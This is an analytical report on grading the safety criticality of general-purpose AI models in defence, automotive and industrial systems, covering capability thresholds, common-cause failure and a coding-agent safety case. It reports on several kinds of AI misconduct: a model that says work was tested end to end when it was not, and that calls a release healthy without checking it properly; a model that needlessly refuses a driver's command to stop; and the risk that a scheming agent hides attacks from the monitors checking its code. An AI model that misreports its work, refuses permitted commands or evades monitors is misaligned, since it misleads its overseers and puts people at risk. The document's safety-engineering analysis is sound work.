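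The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can copy good governance from other industries. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, and the methods it needs may not exist yet.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company had written a commitment down, not whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. They acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. The low totals partly reflect the comparison with industries that have had decades of practice. The 34% score is for a version of Anthropic's policy that predates the February 2026 rewrite.

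Some individual findings matter more here than the totals. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. A defence programme that skips work on SwCI 1 software needs an official with the authority to accept a high risk. At most of these companies, an outsider could not tell from the framework who would have that authority.

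### The comparison with safety integrity levels

Capability levels have two things in common with the safety integrity levels (SILs) that engineers have used for decades. Both sort things into a few ordered steps, and a higher step means more work. In IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, SILs run from 1 to 4. For a safety function in continuous use, SIL 1 corresponds to between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million, and SIL 4 to between one in 100 million hours and one in a billion.

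Safety integrity levels (SILs) and capability levels measure nearly opposite things. A SIL is a requirement placed on a safety function, and people have reason to trust their lives to a component that meets SIL 4. A capability level describes the model itself, and people have more reason to restrain a model as its level rises. Reaching CB-2 therefore does not qualify a model for use in a brake controller.

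SILs are also hard to justify for software. If software fails once every 100 million hours, a tester would have to run it for about 11,400 years on average to observe one failure. Engineers instead use the development techniques that the standard recommends for a level and assume that the software is reliable enough. Critics have long objected that there is little evidence for this assumption. The Department of Defense had a similar worry when it left failure probability out of its software grades.

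This problem would be worse for capability levels, which have no target rate at all. Buhl and colleagues offer one, only as an illustration, in their sketch of a safety case. They treat a model's risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a test of virology or hacking into such a probability.

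An SwCI and a capability level also differ in when the safety work happens. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for frontier AI mostly defend a finished model by reporting that testers found nothing wrong with it. In aerospace, they argue, a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. An SwCI fits that tradition because it determines how closely engineers must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code. A capability level mostly determines which safeguards a provider applies to a model it has already trained. Anthropic's plans at the R&D threshold do include logging its development work and checking training data, but a model has to be very capable before that threshold applies.

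### Below every threshold and still SwCI 1

Capability thresholds do, however, address deliberate misuse, which the defence method cannot. A mishap is by definition unintended, so a functional hazard analysis of the depot's newsletter assistant would not cover the possibility that a clerk could use it to design a nerve agent. The provider's tests do cover it, and one set of tests applies to every agent that anyone builds on the model. This avoids considerable repeated testing, because GenAI.mil has hundreds of thousands of agents.

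However, the thresholds start roughly where the defence severity scale ends. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. The Department of Defense would class a truck failing to stop and killing one person as a catastrophic mishap, but Anthropic's scale does not cover an event that small.

An engineer can infer almost nothing about a model's SwCI from its capability grade, or the reverse. A small, old model that could not help anyone build a weapon, break into a network or speed up research would be below every company's thresholds, but it would be SwCI 1 if the depot let it control the brakes with no possible intervention. Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer to the public without extra safeguards, would be SwCI 5 if it only drafted the newsletter.

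The same shortcoming can make a model look safer when it is graded by capability and make it more dangerous in a particular job. Companies often argue that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm, which Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. To support its finding that Mythos 5 was well below its human researchers, Anthropic listed examples of the model's shortcomings. In one, the model reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. In another, it said that it had tested some work from end to end when it had not. These failings are reassuring to someone who worries about AI taking over AI research, but they are the hazard for the officer at the depot gate, who needs to know whether anyone has really checked the brakes.

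Providers do measure ordinary error. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 attempted more factual questions than Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. But no threshold depends on either result, and an error rate on general-knowledge questions is a poor guide to how often a model will misread a brake-sensor log.

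The safeguards can add hazards. If the depot builds its cab warning on Fable 5 and a message about brake-fluid chemistry triggers a filter, Opus 4.8 will answer instead, and the engineer's tests of Fable 5 will not cover that answer. The safeguards can also reduce performance on ordinary work. Paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because hacking filters interfered with tasks that involved no hacking.

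Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to a defence grade, because it depends on how much people rely on a system and what the system can access. An analyst needs much the same facts to assign a control category. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside the major AI companies, and it can see what its own models are allowed to do within the company. It expects the threshold to apply later to governments, where it would need the customer to provide that information.

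## Grading a model by its most critical use

A provider could instead grade a model by the harm its ordinary errors might do. The simplest way is to give the whole model the grade of the most critical function it serves anywhere. Under this rule, the depot's model would be SwCI 1 even in the newsletter office, because one experimental truck uses it to control the brakes.

### How carmakers apply the rule

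Carmakers use a version of this rule for programs that share a computer. Their standard, ISO 26262, grades functions by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Engineers rate three things: how severe the injuries from a failure could be (severity), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous (exposure), and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability). The worst rating on all three gives ASIL D, and each one-step improvement in any rating lowers the grade by a letter. The grade below A is QM, for "quality management", which requires only a well-run development process.

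One computer in a car might run both the emergency braking, at ASIL D, and the trip counter, at QM. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), from the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association ZVEI, describes two ways to build such a unit. In a "maximum ASIL" design, developers build all the software to the highest grade any function needs, so the trip counter also goes through the ASIL D process. In a "mixed ASIL" design, each program keeps its own grade, but the developers must show that the trip counter cannot interfere with the brakes. If they can't show this, the software as a whole can be trusted only as much as its least trustworthy part.

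Interference can happen in three ways. The trip counter could overwrite memory that the braking software uses, so a hardware unit blocks each program from writing outside its own area. The trip counter could also occupy the processor when the braking software needs to run, so a watchdog timer checks that the braking software runs on time. Finally, if brake data passes through low-grade software, that software could corrupt it. Checksums catch many of these errors, as do plausibility checks, such as rejecting a speed of zero received 20 milliseconds after a speed of 100 km/h. The mechanisms that keep the programs apart must meet the highest grade of any program on the computer.

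ZVEI describes the maximum design as typical where much of the software is safety-related. It describes the mixed design as typical where little of the software is safety-related or where developers need to include other companies' software. The maximum design avoids the work of separation but takes more development effort. It also makes it hard to include "black-box" software from outside suppliers, because the developers often cannot find out how the supplier built it. The maximum design does not guarantee error-free software, and an error in one part can still spread to another.

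Under that advice, a general-purpose model belongs in a mixed design, because most of its uses have nothing to do with safety and the integrator gets it from an outside supplier. But a mixed design needs boundaries between functions, and a model has none in its weights, since the same weights produce both the newsletter and the brake command. The depot could run two copies of the model on separate computers with separate permissions, which would stop a flood of newsletter requests from delaying the brakes. But both copies would still have the same defects, because separation only stops one program from disrupting another.

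### An outside review of Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the three ASIL factors to a frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reviews a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the model. The six reviewers were safety specialists from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the team.

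DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind thought a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to do that, and its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short. The reviewers praised the clarity of the argument. But DeepMind had not analysed how critical the system was, so nobody could tell how strong the evidence needed to be, and the reviewers made their own assessment.

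**Severity.** The safety case did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set their own threshold at a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based it partly on a New York AI law and a British government risk scale. Harm this severe would belong in the top category of any recognised classification and is far above the US defence standard's threshold for a catastrophic mishap.

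**Exposure.** DeepMind said that its safety case applied to "internal deployment", without saying which teams would use the model or for what. If the phrase covered all of Google, the model could be used throughout a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Android, Chrome and Google Cloud, and exposure could be very high. If it covered only Google DeepMind, far fewer people and systems would be involved, but the reviewers still considered exposure substantial because DeepMind's own technology has effects worldwide.

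**Controllability.** A scheming model would by definition try to hide what it was doing, so people might not notice in time to stop it. DeepMind relied partly on human oversight but did not describe it in enough detail for the reviewers to assess it. The reviewers noted that people who oversee AI can trust it too readily, tire of alerts or be manipulated by its output.

The reviewers concluded that the three factors together indicated high criticality, though they did not assign an ASIL letter. They wrote that a comparable profile in a car or an aircraft would trigger the most stringent requirements, including formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets, diverse evidence and independent assessment. The published safety case fell short of these requirements, and the reviewers considered this typical of the field.

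The engineering documents the reviewers listed as missing are similar to those a defence programme would have to produce. DeepMind had described three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions), but only in narrative form, with no log of hazards, causes and severities. It had not set a target for reducing risk, linked its tests to specific safety requirements or estimated the remaining risk. DeepMind may have had such documents without publishing them. It was also unclear whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. The reviewers held the safety case to the stricter standard of a release decision.

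The high criticality rating seems reasonable on the facts available, but it depends on a broad reading of "exposure". The reviewers took the word to mean how many people and systems a failure could reach, whereas car engineers use it to mean how often a vehicle is in a dangerous situation. The reviewers could not work out that reach from the model alone. To interpret the safety case at all, they had to write their own description of the system around the model. It listed eleven components, including the people assigning and reviewing tasks, the model's memory, its tools and the monitoring. DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model itself.

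Grading a model by its most critical use therefore requires a list of its uses. DeepMind could have written one, since the users were its own colleagues. A provider selling to the public has to guess the uses, and a cautious guess will nearly always lead to the top grade.

### One defect in a thousand systems

The best argument for grading the model itself is common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component or a defect. Suppose 1,000 integrations use the same model, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a failure that costs $500,000. If the failures are independent, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × $500,000 = $500,000 a year. If all the risk instead comes from one shared defect, which has a 0.1% chance per year of making every integration fail, the expected loss is still 0.001 × $500 million = $500,000 a year, but a failure would mean a single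 loss of $500 million instead of separate losses of $500,000.

| | Independent failures | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Chance of a year with no loss | About 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of losing $10 million or more in a year | Less than one in a billion billion | 0.1% |
| Loss if the shared defect strikes | Not applicable | $500 million |

If the integrations fail independently, a loss of $10 million would require at least 20 of them to fail in the same year, when on average only one does.

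The difference matters for the defence grade because the catastrophic category begins at $10 million. A $500,000 loss is only marginal, so an analyst grading one of these integrations could not give it a grade more critical than SwCI 3, even if nobody could intervene in the model's actions. A $500 million loss is catastrophic, and the same degree of control would make the grade SwCI 1. All 1,000 analysts could therefore grade their own integrations correctly without any of them recording the largest risk.

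Grading the model by its most critical use would not reveal that risk either, because every integration in the example is marginal. To find the $500 million loss, somebody has to add up the losses that a shared defect could cause. Common-cause failure is a good reason for assessing the model as a whole, but not for giving it the highest grade among its uses.

In practice, the integrations would share only part of their risk. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor. If this factor were one tenth, the chance of losing $500 million would fall to 0.01% a year. That would greatly reduce the risk but leave the SwCI unchanged, because the SwCI does not depend on probability.

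The example probably overstates how often a shared defect would cause failures everywhere at once. The defect does harm only where an input triggers it, and the provider could withdraw the model after the first few failures. But a bad update that reaches all customers at the same time leaves less time to react. Barrett and colleagues recall that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024.

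This problem matters to insurers because they can cover many small independent losses much more easily than one huge loss. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has warned that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across many industries at once. The broker considers this build-up of risk hard to model with existing methods.

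### How often different models make the same mistake

Losses can spread even if customers try to reduce the shared risk by using models from different providers, according to research from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen reported in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026). Several teams have measured how much models' errors overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even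 when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are likely to mislead almost any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen. Tieman and Markou studied 38 models from 20 providers and looked for groups of five whose members produced text in different ways. When each group answered by majority vote, the most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by other groups of similar ability. They think the benefit was modest partly because the models were so alike to begin with.

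*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is closer to safety engineering than tests with multiple-choice questions are. It tested an old method for making software reliable, in which several teams write the same program independently and the system uses the majority's output. This works well only if the programs fail on different inputs, and an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson found that programs by human teams often failed on the same ones.

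Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. For example, two programs that independently fail 4 and 5 of 10 tests would share 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 failures on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, rising to 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This is a safety problem because a backup is most useful when conditions are unusual.

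Voting among five programs raised the proportion that passed every test from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure fell to 24%. Changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Customers who write different instructions for the same model should not assume that their systems will fail independently.

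The evidence conflicts on whether better models fail together more often. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The tasks differed, and many of the models in both studies are now well behind the best available. In all three studies, the models worked on the same questions or problems, whereas a model writing a newsletter and a model monitoring brakes receive very different inputs. The results are therefore more useful for judging whether one model can check another than for estimating the beta factor of 1,000 unrelated integrations.

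At the depot gate, for example, the model qualifies for control category 3 only because independent equipment also checks the brakes. If the brake-testing machine used a model from a different provider, the engineer could expect fewer shared mistakes than with two copies of the same model, but she could not assume independence. A human inspector may be a better check. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 medical cases, in which doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than models' errors did from one another. This advantage can disappear once the person sees the model's answer, so the inspector should take the measurements before reading the model's summary.

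### The case against a top grade for everything

The most obvious objection is the extra work. The newsletter now needs only a safety engineer's assessment, but at SwCI 1 it would need the full set of analyses and tests. The provider could test the model itself once for all its customers, but each customer would still have to test its own instructions, tools and safeguards. A single customer who connected the model to a truck's brakes would also raise the requirements for all the others.

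Some of the required work may also be impossible. Engineers can review the program that runs a model, but the model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of weights. Nobody can trace a brake warning from a written requirement through a design to particular weights, as they could with ordinary code. Engineers can still test the model, but Barrett and colleagues argue from experience in other safety-critical industries that behavioural tests of a black-box model are not enough for a high-criticality decision. Because unfinished SwCI 1 tasks count as a high risk, the highest-use rule, applied literally, would require a senior official to accept that risk even when the model is used for a newsletter about retirements and parking.

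Finally, a grade that almost every model shares cannot help set priorities. If the depot's engineer had five SwCI 1 entries and a month for testing, she would have to ask what the model controlled in each place before deciding where to start.

The rule is more useful within a single system, where carmakers apply it. If one assistant in a truck's cab answers questions about the manual and warns of failing brakes, the integrator knows both functions and can give the assistant the higher grade. Assessing common-cause failure requires a separate record of which systems depend on each model and how large their combined losses could be if it failed. The Department of Defense could keep such a record for GenAI.mil, where it can see every agent. A commercial provider knows how many customers it has, but usually has to ask them how much harm a failure would cause.

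## Grading each integration

Many safety engineers would grade each integration instead of the model, because an integrator usually knows what a failure would do. The engineer at the truck depot did this when she graded five integrations of one model.

### Safety as a property of a system

This view predates today's AI models. According to the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), a companion to the system safety standard, safety is "a property of a system, not a property of the components". When the context changes, so do the system's safety properties, including the interlocks and checks that engineers added to reduce risk.

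The department's example is a weapon control system that once worked alone. Engineers later connect it to a command system, which sends it targets and orders. The weapon system treats everything it receives as coming from a trusted source and cannot check whether an order is valid. A mistake in the command system could now send a weapon to the wrong target, even if nobody has changed the weapon system's own software.

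An integrator can create the same kind of hazard by feeding a language model text that the model cannot check. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. A speech recogniser turns the driver's words into text, a language model selects a command, and a script carries it out. The team spoke thirty commands into a laptop for each of four models. In one run, the request "Slow down and move to the right lane" reached Claude Opus 4.5 as empty text, and the model selected a move to the left lane. Testing the model on correctly typed commands would not have revealed this fault.

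### Whether the principle holds for AI models

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) applies the same principle to AI, mainly to deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a phishing email about an urgent deadline is an ordinary email. The harm comes from the web page it links to, which the model has no access to, so the only way for a model to reliably refuse to write phishing emails is to refuse to write any emails. Someone making a biological weapon would likewise ask mostly general questions about synthetic biology. A propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

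They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A provider can also look for misuse afterwards. An analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account has far more evidence than a model judging a single request.

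Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They think providers should train models to refuse to make sexual abuse imagery of children, because it is harmful however it is used. They also think their argument applies less strongly to many other kinds of failure.

In May 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, covers both levels by sorting safeguards into measures that change the model, measures around it and measures in society. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, argues that controls on training data, on the model itself and on the surrounding system each fail in characteristic ways when used alone.

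The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask where someone can judge whether a use is harmful, while O'Keefe asks where someone can do something about it. Another result from the Talk2Drive test shows that these can be different places. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. A needless refusal wastes a few seconds in a chat window, but in a moving car it is a failure to stop. Although the refusal is dangerous because of where the model is deployed, it comes from the model itself, and an integrator has little say in how a provider trains its models. The integrator could switch to one of the other three models, which all chose to stop, or fit a stop button that bypasses the model. Feakins and colleagues offer the refusal as evidence that such failures exist, not as an estimate of how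 often they happen, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is now a very old model.

The same two questions give different answers for different harms.

| Harm | What makes it harmful | What an integrator can do | What a provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | The page it links to | Nothing useful, if the integrator is the attacker | Look for suspicious patterns across an account |
| Sexual abuse imagery of children | The content itself | Filter the output | Train the model to refuse; filter the output |
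| Misread brake-sensor log | The decision that depends on it | Add independent checks | Make such errors rarer for every customer |
| Refusal to stop a car | The car is moving | Fit a control that bypasses the model | Retrain the model |
| Defect that affects many customers | The systems that rely on the model | Keep a fallback for one system | Correct the defect for everyone |

The harm depends on context in every row except the one on abuse imagery, which supports grading integrations. The phishing row shows a limit, because the method needs an integrator who wants to know the hazards, and a customer building a phishing service will not carry out a hazard analysis. In that case the provider, or whoever runs the victim's email, has to act.

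The provider may still need context to act well. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes that the same request can be harmless from one person and harmful from another. Wherever a provider draws the line for refusals, it will block some legitimate users and let some attackers through. Attackers can easily invent a harmless reason for a request, so the paper proposes checking facts about the user that are harder to fake, such as their institution. Anthropic did something similar when it gave selected partners Mythos 5 and everyone else the same weights behind extra filters. But if a provider publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without those filters or checks, leaving only the protections trained into it.

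The biological example is also dated. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that the dangerous information was already on the internet and that the hard steps were in the laboratory. By June 2026, Anthropic was treating Mythos 5 as past its threshold for known weapons, and that judgement did not depend on any customer's context.

### Whether "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. The paper responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts defined the safety of an AI system as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Drawing heavily on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, Dobbe objects that this definition confuses safety with reliability.

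Testers can measure a model's reliability in isolation by checking how often its answers are right, but this doesn't establish whether the system using the model is safe. A system can be harmful even when its components are reliable. For example, an accurate facial recognition system can help its owner persecute a minority. A system can also be safe when a component is sometimes wrong. Airlines can use imperfect AI weather forecasts because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather.

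Dobbe argues that people can set safety goals only for a whole system, and must then work out what those goals require of the model. A provider with no particular system in mind has no goals to start from, so it cannot make any claim about safety.

The last step concerns what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software lacks the physical limits that steel and concrete place on a bridge designer, so developers keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should do or, worse, what it should not do. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case. Building products on somebody else's model worsens the problem by further separating the people who make the software from the people who know the job. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe would prefer a simpler model or another solution.

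The first two steps show that nobody can certify a model as safe for every use. But the same is true of a pump, and engineers build safe systems out of pumps. Dobbe's own weather example shows that an imperfect model can be part of a safe system. The label "safe general-purpose AI" is therefore contradictory, but this does not rule out using a general-purpose model safely in a particular deployment.

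Complexity is a better reason for caution, but it has to be tested case by case. An integrator can measure speed, for example. In the Talk2Drive test, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 1.8 seconds on average to turn speech into a command, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 51 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons before it answers, once took 105 seconds, or about 2.9 kilometres at the same speed. Feakins and colleagues consider reasoning models entirely unsuitable for this job. That may change, since all four models date from 2025 or earlier, but a small program that recognises the word "stop" already avoids such long delays.

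### RobotCorp's coding agent

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) gives a worked example of assuring a single integration. Stephen Barrett, who also led the review of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety case, led the team. They invented a company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Four people played the engineers and the decision-maker over twelve weeks.

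RobotCorp first hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. But DeepMind had made that argument for use inside Google, where it could assume oversight from Google's own staff and controls, which customers don't get with the model. The reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, and RobotCorp could not accept even a hundredth of that. Several objections to DeepMind's argument also remained unanswered. RobotCorp's engineers therefore had to write their own safety case, and they narrowed the plan from general use across the company to a coding agent for the product development team.

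RobotCorp must justify everything inside the boundary. This includes Gemini 2.5 as RobotCorp has configured it, with the company's surrounding software and a set of permissions. It also includes the checks on the agent's code, the robot features that limit the damage from bad code, and the monitoring for attacks on the company's other systems.

The things RobotCorp relies on but does not justify are outside the boundary. The most important is the base Gemini 2.5 agent as Google supplies it. The others are the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, the law and the person making the decision. The model is partly inside the boundary and partly outside it, because RobotCorp can justify how it set the model up and what it allows the model to do, but not how Google trained it.

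The engineers aim to show that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss of more than $10 million, counted over the whole life of the robots that contain the agent's code. They divide that chance among three sources.

| Source of harm | Share of the permitted chance | Where the argument is |
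|---|---|---|
| People using the agent maliciously | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case, outside the project |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case, outside the project |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Developed in the trial |

Three quarters of the permitted risk therefore depends on arguments that the project left out. The engineers had not yet divided the scheming share between harm through the robots' code and harm through the company's other systems, such as finance, and the draft assigns all of it to the robots' code. No one had explained where the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from, either.

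RobotCorp did not assign an SwCI, which would depend on whether the safeguards were truly independent of the agent and of one another.

The engineers designed those safeguards assuming that the agent is trying to do harm and writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. Every change must correspond to an approved requirement or change request. Several tools then check it on systems that the agent cannot alter. Another check covers all the agent's changes together, because the agent could spread an attack over many harmless-looking changes. Two people review any change that affects safety, and they see the agent's explanation only after their first look. If bad code still gets through, physical limits on the robot are meant to prevent injury.

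### What RobotCorp takes on trust

With these safeguards, RobotCorp can know less about the model. According to the decision-maker's statement, they need not understand Gemini's internal architecture because only its results matter. That is reasonable if the checks work no matter what the model does, but the checks depend on beliefs about the model.

One belief is that the imagined attacker is at least as capable as the real agent. RobotCorp has no test results from the provider that it could use to check this. Barrett and colleagues suggest that providers publish such results for specific configurations.

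RobotCorp also relies on the version number. The safety claim applies to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but cannot add it to the product until it passes the checks again. If Google changed the model without changing the version number, this rule would not be triggered. The agent might also become more capable within one version, as it builds up context about the code and the people who review it.

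The engineers have not yet shown that the checking tools miss different faults. If the tools all miss the same faults, using several is no better than using one. The engineers also found no standard precedent for the check on combined changes, so they had nothing to compare its performance with.

When the trial ended, nearly all the evidence for the new safeguards was still "to be gathered", and RobotCorp's decision had changed from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for more safety work. The trial is good evidence that an integrator can draw a clear boundary around a general-purpose model and find the gaps in its own argument, but it provides no evidence that the finished safeguards would reach 1 in 10,000.

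### Repeated work and low grades

In twelve weeks, a small team produced a partial draft for one coding agent. Another robot company using Gemini 2.5 would have to start again, even on questions with the same answer for both companies, such as how well the model can hide an attack in code. Barrett and colleagues call this "a major structural problem" for a technology that millions of organisations are building on. At GenAI.mil, assessing every agent would take centuries of working time, even at one day each.

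Integrators also have a reason to grade their own integrations low, because a lower grade means less work. In the depot's workshop, an engineer who accepts that the maintenance suggestions are not safety-critical can assign SwCI 3 instead of SwCI 2 and so avoid analysing the design. Both readings of the standard are defensible, and a team that is behind schedule will find the one that requires less work more convincing. How often this happens is unknown.

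An integrator can also get a good result by choosing where to draw the system's boundary. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to ask whether a safety case holds only because someone narrowed the system. RobotCorp's engineers narrowed theirs openly and recorded what they left out, but a less careful company could do the same without disclosing it. The trial team also wrote tests of whether the decision-maker understood the case, but the decision-maker or the project group would mark several of them. Many commercial integrators answer to nobody outside the company until something goes wrong.

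### Uses and losses outside the boundary

An integration's grade covers only the uses its analyst knew about. RobotCorp's policy bars its safety and cybersecurity teams from using the coding agent, because the agent could then influence the checks on its own work. But no technical barrier enforces the ban, and the engineers admit that a breach might go unnoticed. The depot had the same problem when a driver asked the newsletter assistant about soft brakes.

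Even a permitted use can change over time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can assess a model's safety properties apart from the surrounding system, because things such as prompts, retrieved documents, tools and users' working habits strongly shape the model's behaviour. So if an integrator assesses the system only once and people later edit the prompts, the grade no longer applies to the system in use.

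No one is clearly responsible for the total risk across integrations. Suppose 1,000 robot companies each just meet RobotCorp's target, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm in each three-month period, and their failures are independent. Over the four periods in a year, the probability that at least one company causes unacceptable harm is 1 − 0.9999^4,000, or about 33%, even though every company meets its target. Common-cause failure could make matters worse by concentrating the harm in a single event.

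RobotCorp's engineers listed as a gap in their understanding the harm that could follow if the whole industry came to accept AI agents writing safety-critical code. They decided that this did not affect RobotCorp's decision and passed the question to the part of the analysis about whether the company is making the right decision in the first place. A different team member wrote that part, and its list of gaps reads "None identified".

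## Meeting a grade with a model built by someone else

The depot's engineer graded the cab warning SwCI 1, so she has to carry out the full set of analyses and tests on it. But she did not build the model. She can send it text and read its replies, but probably cannot see its weights, training data or any record of the provider's design decisions. Integrators had this problem before AI, because defence systems have used other companies' operating systems for decades.

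### Rules for bought-in software

Buying a component does not lower its grade. The Department of Defense tells programmes to identify the hazards and make the risk acceptable however they obtained the component, in Appendix D of the *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook*. The department notes that commercial software often looks cheaper because nobody has yet done the safety work that a defence developer would have done. Vendors usually supply a compiled program and a user manual, and may never have written the design documents that an analyst needs.

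The department sets out six minimum steps. The integrator follows the usual method from a functional hazard analysis to a level of rigor, which the customer must accept. The integrator then gathers evidence that it has done the work and states the risk of leaving any task undone. In the last step, the integrator of a closed model can record what it could not do and ask the proper official to accept the risk. If documents are missing, the integrator must still do the analysis, and the department wants it to study the product more thoroughly from the outside to make up for them.

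NASA's *Use of Commercial, Government, and Legacy Software* is stricter. It requires a project to verify and validate an off-the-shelf component to the same level as similar software developed for the purpose. The project must also identify the component's requirements, obtain documentation and usage rights, plan for future support, and regularly review the defects the vendor reports.

NASA's guidance softens the rule with the phrase "to the extent possible". A project using a commercial operating system may limit its tests to the features it uses, in its own environment, without checking every claim the vendor makes. NASA says the project should disable other bought-in functions that its requirements do not cover, or show by analysis and testing that they are safe.

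That works for an operating system because its functions are separate enough to list. The depot's engineer can write requirements for the cab warning and test the model against them. But she cannot switch off the model's ability to write poetry or give medical advice, because the same weights produce everything, and she cannot test every other reply it might give. She can come close to meeting NASA's condition only by designing the truck so that unwanted replies cannot reach anything dangerous.

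### The handbook's score for choosing a product

The handbook includes a method for scoring a product before a programme adopts it. The Department of Defense presents it as an example, not a requirement. It has three parts:

- **Confidence** is how sure the evaluators are that the product will work in its new setting. They consider how well it fits the system, how similar its earlier uses were, what support the vendor offers, and whether they can get design documents, safety analyses, test results and failure reports.
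- **Influence** is how much the product affects the system's hazards, judged from the functions it performs and their control categories.
- **Complexity** is the average of separate scores for safety factors (S), testability (T) and integration (I), or (S + T + I) / 3.

The evaluators then calculate a "measure of success":

confidence × influence × complexity / 125 × 100%

Since 125 is 5 × 5 × 5, each score presumably goes up to 5. A high score must also mean low influence or low complexity, or the percentage would make no sense.

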